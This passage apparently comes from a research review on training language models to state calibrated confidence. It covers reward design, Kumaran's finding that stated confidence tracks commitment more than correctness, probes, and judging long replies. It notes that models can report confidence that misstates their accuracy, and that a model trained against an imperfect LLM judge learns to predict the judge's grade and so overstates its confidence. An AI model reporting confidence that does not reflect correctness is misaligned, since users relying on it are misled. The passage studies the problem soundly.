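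Other researchers have adopted this fix more often than they have tested it. Damani and colleagues, who published a month before Bereket and Leskovec, also left out the division. They were following a 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, and said only that this might help with extreme miscalibration. Tan and colleagues left it out in 2026. The models trained by Damani's and Tan's teams were well calibrated, which is consistent with the explanation, but a direct test would compare the same training with and without the division. A study by He and colleagues made such a comparison for stated thresholds, and the model stopped distinguishing the thresholds when the division was restored. That supports removing it, though for a different task. Bereket and Leskovec trained their models only with the log score. They calculated that the same bias would arise with the Brier score but didn't train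 a model to check.

### What stated confidence measures

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right, which is how users usually interpret it. Eight released models answered questions and stated their confidence. Later, they had to choose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know", a choice they hadn't been told about in advance.

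Kumaran measured how well models' confidence ranked their answers, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. On average, stated confidence scored 0.16 higher at predicting whether a model would keep an answer than at predicting whether the answer was right. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, the probabilities they gave to the answer options predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, and showed no such gap.

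The gap alone could be misleading. If a model answers whenever its confidence is high enough, its confidence will predict well whether it answers, even if that confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model answered, but it predicted correctness no better than chance. This is strong evidence if the option probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether it is right, but they appear to capture less of it in models that reason first.

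These released models weren't trained with a reward like RLCR's, so the result doesn't rule out using training to tie confidence more closely to correctness, as RLCR evidently did on HotpotQA. But developers should check stated confidence against whether the answers are correct, because a model that reliably withholds its low-confidence answers may still be withholding correct answers and giving incorrect ones.

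In their language-model experiments, Che and colleagues used a probe instead of spoken confidence. The probe is a small trained component that calculates a confidence from the model's internal activity after the model has read the question. Damani and colleagues did train spoken confidence, but not on the mixture of questions that caused the collapse. None of these experiments combined spoken confidence, a later threshold and that mixture. Spoken confidence could also get stuck, because a model that almost always says "0%" would rarely say anything else for training to reinforce. Che and colleagues expect this to matter little because models usually start out overconfident.

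If a question can't be answered because it lacks a necessary fact, a model could say "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess with a confidence near zero. Tan and colleagues leave open which response developers should reward.

All these rewards also require a way to judge each answer clearly right or wrong. This is harder for long replies. A reply about a medical condition may contain twenty claims, three of them false, and a single confidence for the whole reply wouldn't tell the reader which three to doubt. Tan and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that attaches a confidence to each sentence and rewards it with the log score, but this still requires a way to judge whether each sentence is true.

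If another language model judges the answers, its mistakes affect the confidence that the first model learns to report. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. The judge will then mark 64% of the answers as correct, and the model will get the most reward by reporting 64% confidence. That is four percentage points too high, because the reward trains the model to predict the judge's grade rather than whether the answer is right.
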